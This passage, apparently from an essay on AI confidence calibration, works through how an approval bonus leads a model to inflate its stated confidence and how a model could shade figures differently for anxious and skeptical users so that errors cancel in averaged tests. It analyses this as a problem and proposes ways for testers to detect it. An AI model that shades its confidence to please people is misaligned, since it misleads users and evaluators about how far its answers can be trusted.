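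A system with good self-knowledge might still shade its figures to please people. The calibration reward described earlier is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p. Suppose that users also like confident answers, and that their approval adds a small bonus of a × q to the reward. The part of the expected reward that depends on q is then

a × q − (q − p)²

which is highest at q = p + a/2. With a = 0.2, the best figure for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 70%. Every figure up to 90% rises by 10 points, and higher ones stop at 100%. If users instead punished confident mistakes more than the reward already does, the model would learn to state figures that are too low.

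Testers can easily find a uniform shift like this by comparing the confidence figures with results, and then subtract it. Shading that depends on the user is harder to detect. If a model overstates its confidence to people who seem anxious for reassurance and understates it to people who seem skeptical, the errors could cancel out in the average. To detect them, testers would have to ask the same questions in the manner of different users and compare the figures. An outside checker doesn't remove the problem if the company that tunes it also wants to please customers.

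A company that can't establish where a model's confidence figure comes from can still display the model's test record and label it as such. That may be less effective with readers. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, "I'm not sure", which is harder to justify, seemed to protect people from wrong answers better than the impersonal "It's not clear".
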